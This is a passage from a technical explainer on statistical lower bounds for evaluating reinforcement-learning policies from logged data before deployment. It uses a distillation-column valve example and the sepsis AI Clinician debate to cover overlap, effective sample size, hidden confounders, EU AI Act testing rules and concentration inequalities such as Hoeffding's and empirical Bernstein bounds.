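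The 95 percent describes the method used to compute the bound. Suppose there were 1,000 copies of the plant, each with the same column, operators and candidate policy, and each keeping its own log. Weather and feed would vary by chance, so the logs would give different bounds. With a valid method and a δ of 0.05, we should expect no more than about 50 of those bounds to exceed the candidate's true expected return. The real plant has only one log, and its operators can't tell whether the bound from that log is one of those that are too high.

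The chance that an approved policy is bad also depends on how many bad policies vendors submit, so it is a different number and can be large.

Suppose vendors submit 1,000 policies to 1,000 plants, and 900 are worse than the baseline while 100 are at least as good. Each plant applies a valid test with a δ of 0.05, so up to 5 percent of the 900 bad policies, or 45, pass. If 45 bad policies and half of the good ones pass, the plants deploy 95 policies, and 47 percent of those are bad even though every test met its guarantee.

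In general, if B bad and G good policies undergo the test, and a fraction q of the good ones pass, the share of deployed policies that are bad can be as high as

δB / (δB + qG).

| Policies tested | δ | Bad policies that pass, at most | Good policies that pass | Bad share of those deployed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 bad, 100 good | 0.05 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 500 bad, 500 good | 0.05 | 25 | 250 | 9% |
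| 900 bad, 100 good | 0.0011 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The last row meets the 2 percent threshold from the earlier example of a $50 million loss, which requires a δ of about 1 in 900 with this supply of policies. If the errors were normally distributed, the same half of the good policies would pass this stricter test with only about three and a half times as many trajectories. But importance-weighted returns have long tails, and the normal approximation is least reliable when δ is tiny.

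The figure of 45 is also a worst case. It assumes that every bad policy is only just below the baseline, and policies far below it pass much less often. Suppose the baseline is 0.70 and a harmful policy has a true expected return of 0.60. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.045, like candidate A's in the earlier example, the policy passes a normal-based 5 percent test about once in 18,000 attempts. With candidate B's standard error of 0.14, it passes about once in 110. The chance that a seriously bad policy passes is therefore far below δ when the log is good, and closer to δ when the log is poor.

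The same test therefore gives different people different assurances. A plant that tests one policy gets a limit on how often the procedure would mislead it. That limit doesn't tell an insurer covering all 95 deployments what share of them are bad, so the insurer should ask vendors how many policies they submitted and how earlier ones performed in service. A regulator that sees only the policies that passed has the same problem.

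Thomas gives an extreme case that shows how little the definition of safety guarantees about any policy the algorithm returns. Consider an algorithm that ignores the log, answers "no solution found" 95 percent of the time, and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. With a δ of 0.05 it is safe for any baseline, because it returns a policy only 5 percent of the time. If the baseline is higher than any policy can reach, every policy it returns is bad. Safety therefore means that, with 95 percent confidence, the algorithm will return either a good policy or none, which is different from having 95 percent confidence that a policy it has returned meets the baseline. A buyer should want to see evidence for the particular policy as well as the algorithm's safety guarantee.

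### Extending the guarantee to other kinds of harm

A guarantee on the average return protects the plant only from a low average return, which may not be the outcome its operators fear most. If the engineer gave steam a heavy weight in the reward, a policy could raise the return while letting the level run high more often. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes algorithms that let the user directly specify which outcomes to avoid. It calls them *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

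The user supplies one or more functions g, each of which measures some undesirable behavior, along with a δ for each. A value of g above zero means that the behavior is unacceptable. If a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns from log D, a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

for every g on the list. "No solution found" always counts as acceptable. The safe algorithm of 2015 is the special case with a single function, g(π) = ρ₋ − ρ(π), which is positive when the policy falls short of the baseline. If an algorithm relies on a false but reasonable assumption, it is *quasi-Seldonian*, the counterpart of semi-safe. The 2019 paper includes a warning for buyers here: users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, so its designer should state them. Nor may a designer turn a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one by simply declaring that it is only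 for normally distributed data.

For the column, the plant might require that the new policy not increase the share of shifts in which the level exceeds 90 percent (δ = 0.001) or the share with off-specification product (δ = 0.05). The engineer only has to recognize and mark bad shifts in the log, without knowing which policies would break these constraints. The algorithm's designer handles the statistics. Because each constraint has its own δ, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 0.051. A plant that wants 95 percent confidence that both hold has to write them as a single constraint or choose smaller values of δ.

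Such a guarantee can include two probabilities that people easily confuse, and lowering one does not change the other. Suppose the plant requires that a high level occur in at most 1 percent of shifts, with a δ of 0.05. The 1 percent limits how often a high level may occur while the policy is in service. δ limits the chance that the algorithm, working from an unrepresentative log, approves a policy that breaks the 1 percent limit.

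Penalizing bad outcomes in the reward does not guarantee that a learned policy will make them less common. Thomas and colleagues tested this approach in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, who inject insulin before meals. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low, which can lead to a coma or death. A conventional algorithm received a reward with a penalty for low blood sugar, estimated every policy's return by importance sampling, and chose the policy with the highest estimate. It often chose one that made low blood sugar more common than under the initial treatment. With limited data the estimates were wrong, and the algorithm had no safeguard against acting on them.

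The Seldonian version could change the treatment only if there was enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, it never proposed a change that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data. Having no failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the true failure rate in the simulator was below about 1.5 percent, but Thomas and colleagues offered the result as a proof of principle, not a treatment. They also made clear that the method does not protect against harms the user never thought of, so engineers who constrain the liquid level in a plant but forget the pressure have no guarantee about the pressure.

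### When the baseline is itself an estimate

Both 2015 definitions treat the baseline as a fixed number. If the plant's contract requires an expected return of 0.70, the baseline is indeed fixed. But many owners want a policy at least as good as the operators, and then 0.70 is only an estimate, the average of the operators' logged returns. If the operators had an unlucky year, their true expected return might be 0.72. A new policy with a true return of 0.71 could then legitimately clear the 0.70 baseline and still run the column worse than the operators do.

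Treating the old policy's estimate as exact can greatly increase the error rate. Suppose the estimates for the old and new policies have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. If the plant ignores the error in the old policy's estimate, a new policy that is only as good as the old one passes a nominal 5 percent test about 12 percent of the time.

One honest remedy is to split δ in two. The plant computes an upper bound on the old policy's return with a δ of 0.025 and a lower bound on the new policy's return with a δ of 0.025, and deploys only if the second is at least as high as the first. This works, but it wastes data because it ignores what the two estimates have in common. They come from the same shifts. A better way is to bound the difference directly. Each logged trajectory with return G and importance weight w provides one estimate of the improvement,

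wG − G = (w − 1)G,

and the average of these has the right expected value, ρ(new) − ρ(old). The plant deploys if the lower bound on that difference is at least zero. Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm for insulin had a constraint of this type, since it compared low blood sugar under the new and initial treatments.

The earlier valve example, with 20 "open" decisions in 100 and expected returns of 0.58 and 0.74, shows the gain. Each "open" contributes (3 − 1) × 0.9 = 1.8 to the difference, and each "hold" contributes (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25, for an average of 0.16. With normal approximations, the two methods give different answers:

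| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, δ = 0.025 each | New policy at least 0.548, old policy at most 0.611 | Reject |
| One bound on the difference, δ = 0.05 | 0.16 − 1.645 × 0.082 = 0.025 | Deploy |

The difference has a smaller standard error here (0.082) than the new policy's estimate alone (0.098), because a log with many lucky "open" decisions raises both policies' estimates at once. But if the heavily weighted trajectories have poor returns, the errors have opposite signs and the difference has the larger standard error. The bound on the difference is then correctly lower, while the plant that treats its baseline as exact gets a bound that is too high for its data.

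None of this matters much for a plant with years of records, because its average is accurate to the third decimal place. Its operators can treat the baseline as fixed, provided the column still runs as it did in those years.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed general rules for AI products, but a plant cannot yet rely on it to settle some of these choices, because its special duties for *high-risk* systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, largely because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

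Once these rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 15* will require providers to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. The duty to declare an accuracy level would not by itself oblige a vendor that declares an expected return of 0.74 to say how wrong that figure might be.

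The rule on testing comes closer to a statistical guarantee. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A lower bound with a δ of 0.05 and a baseline of 0.70, fixed in advance, seems to fit that description well, but a rule that the point estimate must exceed 0.70 arguably fits it too. The article does not mention confidence bounds or give a value of δ, so the provider must decide whether to use a bound and what δ to set. The provider cannot move the baseline afterwards, though, because the thresholds must be "prior defined".

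How these requirements reach a learned controller depends on the industry:

| Where the controller works | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, from August 2, 2028, if the controller is a safety component and the device needs third-party assessment |
| Machinery | Through new machinery rules that the Commission must write, to apply by August 2, 2028 |
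| Civil aviation | Through future aviation rules, in which the Commission must take the requirements into account |

The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the Act's direct scope so that manufacturers would not face two overlapping sets of rules. For aviation, it keeps the existing authorities and certification procedures. It sets no confidence level for any of the three.

Many industrial controllers may fall outside the high-risk category. The regulation redefined a *safety component* as one that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers, and the regulation's preamble excludes systems meant solely for performance optimization or automation. A vendor could describe the column's controller that way, as a means of saving steam. The controller might still meet the second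 half of the definition, since a policy that keeps a drain valve shut can endanger people whatever its purpose. Even then, it would be high-risk only if it was part of a product that the Act covers, or had one of the listed uses.

If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before its deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

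Standards may eventually supply some of the numbers. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product law, and the Commission must publish guidelines by August 1, 2027, on how to fit the two together. Engineers already design conventional safety equipment to numerical failure rates. Such a rate limits how often a device fails in service, whereas δ limits how often a test approves a bad policy, so a standard could set a failure rate without setting δ. For now, a plant operator that wants a lower bound at a particular δ has to write that requirement into its contract with the vendor.

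## Checking whether the logs can support a guarantee

Even if a plant chooses its baseline, δ and fallback carefully, its logs may not be able to support any guarantee. Engineers can check this before they compute a bound by looking at how the old policy chose its actions, how many decisions each trajectory contains, and what information is missing from the logs. Sepsis treatment is the best-documented example, because several research groups have worked on the same kind of hospital records and publicly debated the results.

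### The AI Clinician

Doctors give sepsis patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels, but how much of each to give is uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states, and defined 25 actions by combining five dose levels of each treatment. The only reward came at the end, and it was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

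"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" built 500 candidate policies, each from a random 80 percent of the records, and evaluated each on the remaining 20 percent with weighted importance sampling. It used the bootstrap to compute a 95 percent lower bound on each candidate's value and selected the policy with the highest bound. It then tested this policy, the AI Clinician, on separate records of 79,073 admissions across the United States. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

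This procedure was careful by the standards of the field, using a lower bound to choose the policy and fresh data to test it. The dispute that followed was mostly about whether the records could support such a comparison at all. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), writing that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients directly.

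### Recorded action probabilities

An importance weight divides by the old policy's probability of the logged action, so the log should contain that probability and everything the old policy observed when it chose. A website can store both each time it picks an advertisement. Hospital records and most plant logs contain actions without their probabilities, so they fail this check. An analyst then has to estimate the probabilities, usually by grouping similar situations and counting how often each action was taken.

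Small errors in these estimates multiply. If the estimates are 5 percent too low for the actions that the new policy favors, a trajectory with 20 such actions gets a weight 2.8 times too large, and the lower bound may be too high. The guarantee is also weaker because it now assumes that the estimated probabilities are right, so the method is at best semi-safe.

Komorowski and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimating the doctors' policy 500 times, each time from a different grouping of the training data. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4 percent of the time. The grouping also affects what an algorithm learns. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a treatment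 policy, then repeated this four times from different random starting points. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices.

One partial test is to predict an outcome that is already known. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid, compares the mortality predicted under the doctors' estimated policy with the actual mortality among patients held out for testing. A large gap means either that practice has changed or that the groups omit something the doctors acted on. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking the weights of the estimated old policy against itself is not a test, because every weight is then necessarily 1.

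Timestamps need checking too. The AI Clinician's data included some laboratory values that the doctors would not yet have seen when they chose a treatment. An estimate of the doctors' policy that relies on such values uses information the doctors could not have acted on.

### Overlap between the old policy and the new one

*Overlap* means that in every situation, the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. Many industrial controllers are deterministic, so they always take the same action in a given situation, and their logs contain no direct evidence about the alternatives.

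For a lower bound, the consequence is less dangerous than it sounds, provided that returns can't be negative. The average importance-weighted return covers only the actions that the old policy takes:

Σ π_new(a) × G(a), over actions with π_old(a) > 0 ≤ Σ π_new(a) × G(a), over all actions.

The left side omits some terms, none of which can be negative, so it can't exceed the right side, which is the new policy's true expected return. A valid lower bound on the left side is therefore also a valid lower bound on that return.

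The guarantee may also be useless if the old controller never takes an action that the new policy might take. In the earlier valve example, the new policy opens the drain with probability 0.6, for a return of 0.9, and holds it with probability 0.4, for a return of 0.5. If the old controller always holds, every logged decision has a weight of 0.4 and a weighted return of 0.2. More data will not raise the average above 0.2, although the new policy's expected return is 0.74. With 20 such decisions in a row, the weight falls to about one in 100 million. This failure shows up as an average weight that stays well below 1 as the log grows.

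Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, does not have this protection. Here it would give an estimate of 0.5, the return from holding. If opening the valve ruined the product and earned 0, the new policy's expected return would be 0.2, but the estimate would still be 0.5.

Something similar happened when Komorowski and colleagues evaluated, for comparison, a sepsis policy that never gives either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that this "zero-drug" policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. The score was misleading because the sickest patients almost always receive drugs, so the estimate for the zero-drug policy came from patients healthy enough to do without them. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in 2018.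 *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) cites such scores as a reason to do no statistical off-policy evaluation of its sepsis policy.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed with this explanation of the zero-drug score but denied that it applied to the AI Clinician, which recommended vasopressors more often than the doctors gave them. That answers the criticism that the system had simply learned to withhold treatment, but its own score could still have had the same problem, because the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations weren't a random sample either. Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the work doesn't resolve this, since they used one-hour steps and only the 5,366 patients who had received both treatments.

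A deterministic controller can also appear to have overlap when it has none. Suppose it opens the drain valve whenever the pressure is high, but the log records only the level. At any given level, the valve will be open on some occasions and closed on others, and an engineer who counts them might conclude that the controller opens it with probability 0.2. But the controller opened it only because the pressure was high, so the shifts with an open valve had higher pressure than the rest.

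The best remedy is to plan for overlap before collecting the logs. Where two valve settings are both acceptable, the old controller can choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice. This won't cover actions the plant's operators consider unsafe to try. Steier notes that when the data do not cover the states a target policy would reach, no method can reliably improve on the old policy without further assumptions. Steier advises users with poor coverage not to deploy until they can collect more data.

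### The number of decisions in a trajectory

Even with good overlap at every step, a long trajectory may contain too little evidence. The *effective sample size* measures how much is left. The earlier limit on the standard error from n logged trajectories was √(E[w²] / n), where E[w²] is the mean squared weight. With m trajectories from the new policy itself, every weight is 1 and the limit is √(1 / m). The two are equal when

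m = n / E[w²].

Suppose the old policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.9. Each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.8 if the log shows the first action and by 0.2 if it shows the second. The mean squared weight for one step is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. If the choices at different steps are independent, the mean squared weight for a whole trajectory is 1.64 raised to the number of steps. Over 10 steps, the largest possible weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The mean squared weight is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, so 10,000 logged trajectories have an effective sample size of about 71. Over 20 steps, the mean squared weight is almost 20,000, and the effective sample size of the same 10,000 trajectories is about 0.5.

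The growth is slower if the new policy stays close to the old one:

| New policy's probability of the first action | Mean squared weight for one step | 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps are worth | Of 20 steps | Of 480 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.01 | 9,053 | 8,195 | 84 |
| 0.60 | 1.04 | 6,756 | 4,564 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 1.64 | 71 | 0.5 | practically nothing |

With a decision every minute of an eight-hour shift, a plant could therefore evaluate only a policy that barely differs from the old one.

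The plant can judge whether an effective sample size is large enough by asking whether it would trust that many live trials. If the new policy's returns have a standard deviation of 0.2, a normal-based 95 percent lower bound from 71 live trials would be about 0.04 below the average. So 71 trials would be just enough to certify an average of 0.74 against a baseline of 0.70, but 25 would be too few.

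Engineers usually have to estimate the effective sample size from the log, as (Σw)² / Σw². This estimate can be too optimistic, because it never falls below 1 and the largest possible weights may not have occurred yet. Engineers should also check that the average weight is close to 1. If it is far below 1, the log is probably missing the trajectories that matter most.

Jiang and Li proved in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no unbiased estimator can avoid this growth unless the problem has further structure. Their result covers problems in which every history of observations and actions may lead to a different future. If the only reward comes at the end, and its variance given the history is σ², then any unbiased estimate from n trajectories has a variance of at least σ² × E[w²] / n. In the 10-step example, this lower bound equals the variance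 of an average over 71 live trials.

A similar limit applies to confidence bounds, whether or not the estimate behind them is unbiased. In the 20-step example, suppose there are two plants. At the first, every trajectory earns 0.7. The second is identical, except that any trajectory that takes the first action at least 18 times earns 0. The new policy produces such trajectories 68 percent of the time, so its expected return is 0.70 at the first plant and about 0.23 at the second. The old policy produces them only about once in 5,000 attempts. A log of 1,000 trajectories therefore has an 82 percent chance of containing none, in which case it could have come from either plant. A method with a δ of 0.05 must give a bound no higher than 0.23 at the second plant at least 95 percent of the time. It will therefore give a bound that low at the first plant more than three-quarters of the time, even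 though the new policy's expected return there is 0.70. The log needed to tell the plants apart eventually grows by about 45 percent with each additional step. Methods that assume Markov structure can combine evidence from trajectories that pass through the same state, which can avoid this growth if the assumption holds.

A sepsis record with 13 four-hour steps is long enough that few patients' treatment matches a new policy throughout. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy similar to the AI Clinician, built from the same Boston database, on 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step and so had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes,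 but by the formula above they are upper limits on the effective sample size. At the rate of 25 matches in 3,855, the AI Clinician's larger test set would have contained about 510 matching patients, probably also with unusually short stays.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid discarding the other patients by excluding rarely observed transitions from the model and "softening" the policy for evaluation, so that it took its recommended action 99 percent of the time and some other action 1 percent of the time. Softening makes every weight positive, but some patients still add little information. If the 1 percent is divided evenly among 24 other actions, and doctors were equally likely to take the recommended action or the alternative, one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. In their reply, they also showed that more than 5 percent of doctors had taken the recommended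 action in 513 of the 750 states. This is evidence of overlap at single steps, but even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time in every state, only about one patient in 8,000 would match it for 13 steps in a row.

Recent studies have the same problem, though some now report it. Pei and colleagues used a language model to propose sepsis treatments and a separately trained value function to choose among them. On 500 test patients, the effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient had two-thirds of the weight, even after they capped the ratio at each step at 20. The cap affected 47 percent of the ratios. A simpler policy trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because its small departures from the estimated doctors' policy accumulated.

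Pei and colleagues nevertheless used a doubly robust method to estimate that their policy was better than the doctors' by 0.214 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The results from fitted Q evaluation agreed. But with such a small effective sample of patients, the result depends almost entirely on the fitted value function that both methods share. The two methods also gave very different estimates for the imitation policy, −0.481 with the doubly robust method and 0.583 with fitted Q evaluation. For another policy, the doubly robust estimate was 1.136, which is higher than any possible return. The narrow interval is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

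At a second hospital, the researchers adapted the new policy to the data by mixing it with an estimate of the local doctors' policy. They used the largest share of the new policy that passed fixed tests on validation patients. At every time step, the effective sample size had to be at least 10 percent of the number of patients (and normally at least 10), and no patient could have more than about 10 percent of the total weight. A plant could do the same, but the estimate would apply only to the mixture, so the plant would have to deploy the mixture and might lose most of any improvement.

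Another option is to make fewer decisions. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses 24-hour steps, so three days contain 3 decisions instead of 18. It acknowledges that such long steps may miss a rapid deterioration. A short trajectory is also not always enough. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drug treatment for 44,894 stroke patients with only two decisions each, and the effective sample size was 0.21 percent of the total, or about 94 patients. The most common treatment was 35 times as frequent as the rarest, so overlap was poor from the start.

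### Hidden causes of both action and outcome

Suppose operators can see through a window when the liquid in the column is foaming, but the log doesn't record it. Foaming occurs on half of all shifts and lowers the return from 0.8 to 0.4. Operators open the drain valve on 80 percent of foaming shifts and 20 percent of calm ones, but the valve has no effect. Shifts with the valve closed are mostly calm, so their average return is 0.72. Importance weighting based on the log would therefore give an estimate of 0.72 for a policy that always keeps the valve closed, when its true expected return is 0.60, the same as the operators'.

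Foaming is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome. As with missing overlap, more data doesn't fix the problem; it would only tighten the bound around the wrong number, and the weights would still look normal. Engineers therefore have to ask the operators what they react to and check whether the log contains it. This problem can't arise if a computer chose the actions using only logged observations and its own random numbers, which is another reason to record action probabilities at the source.

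We can bound the error from a hidden cause without knowing what the cause is. Operators kept the valve closed on half of the shifts, with an average return of 0.72. We don't know what the average return would have been if they had kept it closed on the other half, but it must be between 0 and 1. The expected return of always keeping it closed is therefore between 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 and 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, before allowing for sampling error. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, develops bounds that remain valid for sequences of decisions, however strong the confounding is.

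The lower limit is very low when trajectories are long, because few of them follow the new policy from start to finish. For Gottesman and colleagues' 25 matching patients, with survival scored as 1 and death as 0, the same simple calculation gives a lower limit of 25 / 3,855, or less than 1 percent survival, even if all 25 survived. Without some assumption about confounding, those records can't be used to guarantee any useful level of performance for that policy.

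Severity is the most obvious confounder in sepsis, since sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because the records contained bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost no cases where it was withheld. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in a sepsis simulator, where a policy's true performance could be measured. Off-policy evaluation overestimated how well a learned policy would do, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it.

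End-of-life care causes a related problem. Doctors may stop treatment they consider futile, and the patient's death then appears to result from that decision. To exclude such patients, Komorowski and colleagues removed those who had received vasopressors, were taken off them by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours. The exclusion is understandable, but because it depends on the outcome, it removes deaths that followed the end of vasopressor treatment and keeps the survivors, which could make stopping the drug look safer than it is. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies a "palliative confounder" in blood-pressure treatment and argues that standard evaluation misses the resulting failure.

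Many medical studies now report an *E-value*, which measures how strongly a hidden cause would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. The study projected lower mortality under its learned policy, with an odds ratio of 0.81. For a common outcome, that corresponds to an E-value of about 1.46. A hidden cause could account for the whole effect if it made the recommended treatment about 1.46 times as likely and divided the risk of death by about 1.46, and milder illness can easily make that much difference.

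A high E-value isn't sufficient either. In Rhee's stroke study, one version of the reward gave an apparent improvement of 0.0101 over the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. But the reward was based on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee used a model to predict patients' outcomes from their condition before treatment, then subtracted the predictions from the actual outcomes. The improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. This correction may also remove part of a real treatment effect, about 27 percent by Rhee's conservative estimate, but the improvement fell by 75 percent. Industrial rewards can have the same flaw. A policy that is active mainly on easy shifts will look good unless the comparison accounts for how easy they were.

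### Changes since the logs were made

A bound computed from old logs applies to the column as it was then. The trays may have fouled since, or the plant may have changed its feed supplier or replaced a sensor. One can check for such changes by comparing the old policy's average return and its choice of actions from one period to the next. A trend or sudden jump in either is a sign that the bound may no longer apply, but a steady average is only partly reassuring. If the drain valve has started to stick, an old policy that seldom opens it will hardly be affected, but a new policy that opens it often may perform much worse.

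The plant can discard the older logs, but this reduces the effective sample size. Rhee used only admissions from after a 2018 change in Korean treatment guidelines, which left about a third of the registry's 129,033 patients. The AI Clinician's training records ran from 2001 to 2012, so even the newest were six years old when the paper appeared. If engineers can justify a limit on how much the changes could lower the new policy's return, they can subtract it from the bound. Subtracting a limit of 0.03 lowers a bound of 0.72 to 0.69, which is below a baseline of 0.70. Engineers can use past logs to estimate the limit, but a larger change could still happen next year, so the plant will need to keep monitoring the policy after deployment.

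A vendor that supplies the logs can influence the result by choosing which shifts to include, so the plant should ask for the complete record and a reason for every omission. The AI Clinician's test data came from Philips Healthcare, which employed one of the authors. The researchers disclosed this and published their rules for excluding 331 of the 459 intensive care units.

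## Computing a lower bound on the average return from logs

If a log passes these checks, an engineer can use it to compute a lower bound on ρ, the new policy's expected return. Each logged trajectory supplies one number, its importance-weighted return X = w × G. These numbers can't be negative, and over infinitely many trajectories they average to ρ. The engineer now has a general statistical problem, which is to find a value that ρ very probably equals or exceeds. A formula that computes such a value from n samples of X is called a *concentration inequality*. Most subtract a margin from the sample average, and they differ mainly in what the user has to know about the largest value X could take.

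### Bounds that need the largest possible value

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 requires only that the trajectories be independent and that X never exceed a known maximum b. If X̄ is the sample average, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ ≥ X̄ − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose a plant has 1,000 logged trajectories and a largest possible weight of 357, as in the earlier ten-step example. Since no return exceeds 1, b is also 357. With a δ of 0.05, the margin is 357 × √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 13.8. If the sample average is 0.74, the lower bound is about −13.1. This bound is correct but useless, because the return is already known to be at least 0. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.04 would take about 119 million trajectories.

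Hoeffding's margin is large because it allows for the most variable data that could fit between 0 and b, with half the values at 0 and half at 357. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil's *empirical Bernstein* bound of 2009 uses the sample variance V instead:

ρ ≥ X̄ − √(2V × ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The maximum b still appears, but it is now divided by n instead of √n. In the example, the last term falls to about 3.1, which is still enough by itself to put the bound below zero, however little the data vary.

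Anderson's bound, which dates from 1969, replaces the largest possible value with the largest observed one. Sort the weighted returns from lowest to highest as z₁, …, z_n and set z₀ to 0. Then

ρ ≥ z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) × min{1, i/n + ε}, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

and the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. The formula is simpler than it looks. It gives the same result as replacing the highest fraction ε of the weighted returns with zeros and then taking the average. This is safe because a sample can contain too many high values, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the sample above any threshold exceeds the true share by no more than ε.

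With 1,000 trajectories, ε is about 4.3 percent, so the bound replaces the 43 highest weighted returns with zeros. This removes most of the average when a few trajectories have most of the weight. The bound also requires every trajectory to come from the same distribution, so a plant can't use it on a log that combines data from two old controllers.

### Capping the weighted returns

The 2015 bound from Thomas and colleagues removes the need for a maximum. The engineer picks a cap c and replaces every weighted return above c with c itself, so that Y = min(X, c). Since Y is never larger than X, the true average of Y can't be larger than ρ. Any valid lower bound on the capped average is therefore a valid lower bound on ρ too. The capped values lie between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies with c in place of b:

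ρ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V × ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are now the average and variance of the capped values.

In the example with 1,000 trajectories, suppose that a cap of 10 lowers the sample average from 0.74 to 0.55, and that the capped values have a variance of 4. With ln(2/0.05) = 3.689, the calculation is:

- variance term: √(2 × 4 × 3.689 / 1,000) = 0.172
- range term: 7 × 10 × 3.689 / (3 × 999) = 0.086
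- lower bound: 0.55 − 0.172 − 0.086 = 0.292

A bound of 0.29 wouldn't pass a baseline of 0.70, but it does rule out a very bad policy, which Hoeffding's −13.1 could not.

The argument gives only a lower bound, because capping the weighted returns can lower their average but not raise it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error". It adds that if rewards can be negative, the user must first shift and rescale them using a known lower limit. To get an upper bound, an engineer can weight 1 − G instead of G, find a lower bound on the average of 1 − G, and subtract that bound from 1.

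The choice of cap matters a lot. In the earlier ten-step example, the old policy picked each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the new one picks the first with probability 0.9. Suppose that every trajectory has a return of 0.7, so ρ is 0.7, and that a log of 10,000 trajectories contains each kind in its expected proportion.

| Cap c | Average after capping | Margin subtracted | Lower bound |
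|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| 28 | 0.483 | 0.103 | 0.380 |
| 100 | 0.554 | 0.199 | 0.354 |
| 250 (nothing capped) | 0.700 | 0.440 | 0.260 |

A low cap discards most of the average, while a high one makes the margin large again. The best cap rises as the log grows, because more data shrinks the margin but not the loss from capping.

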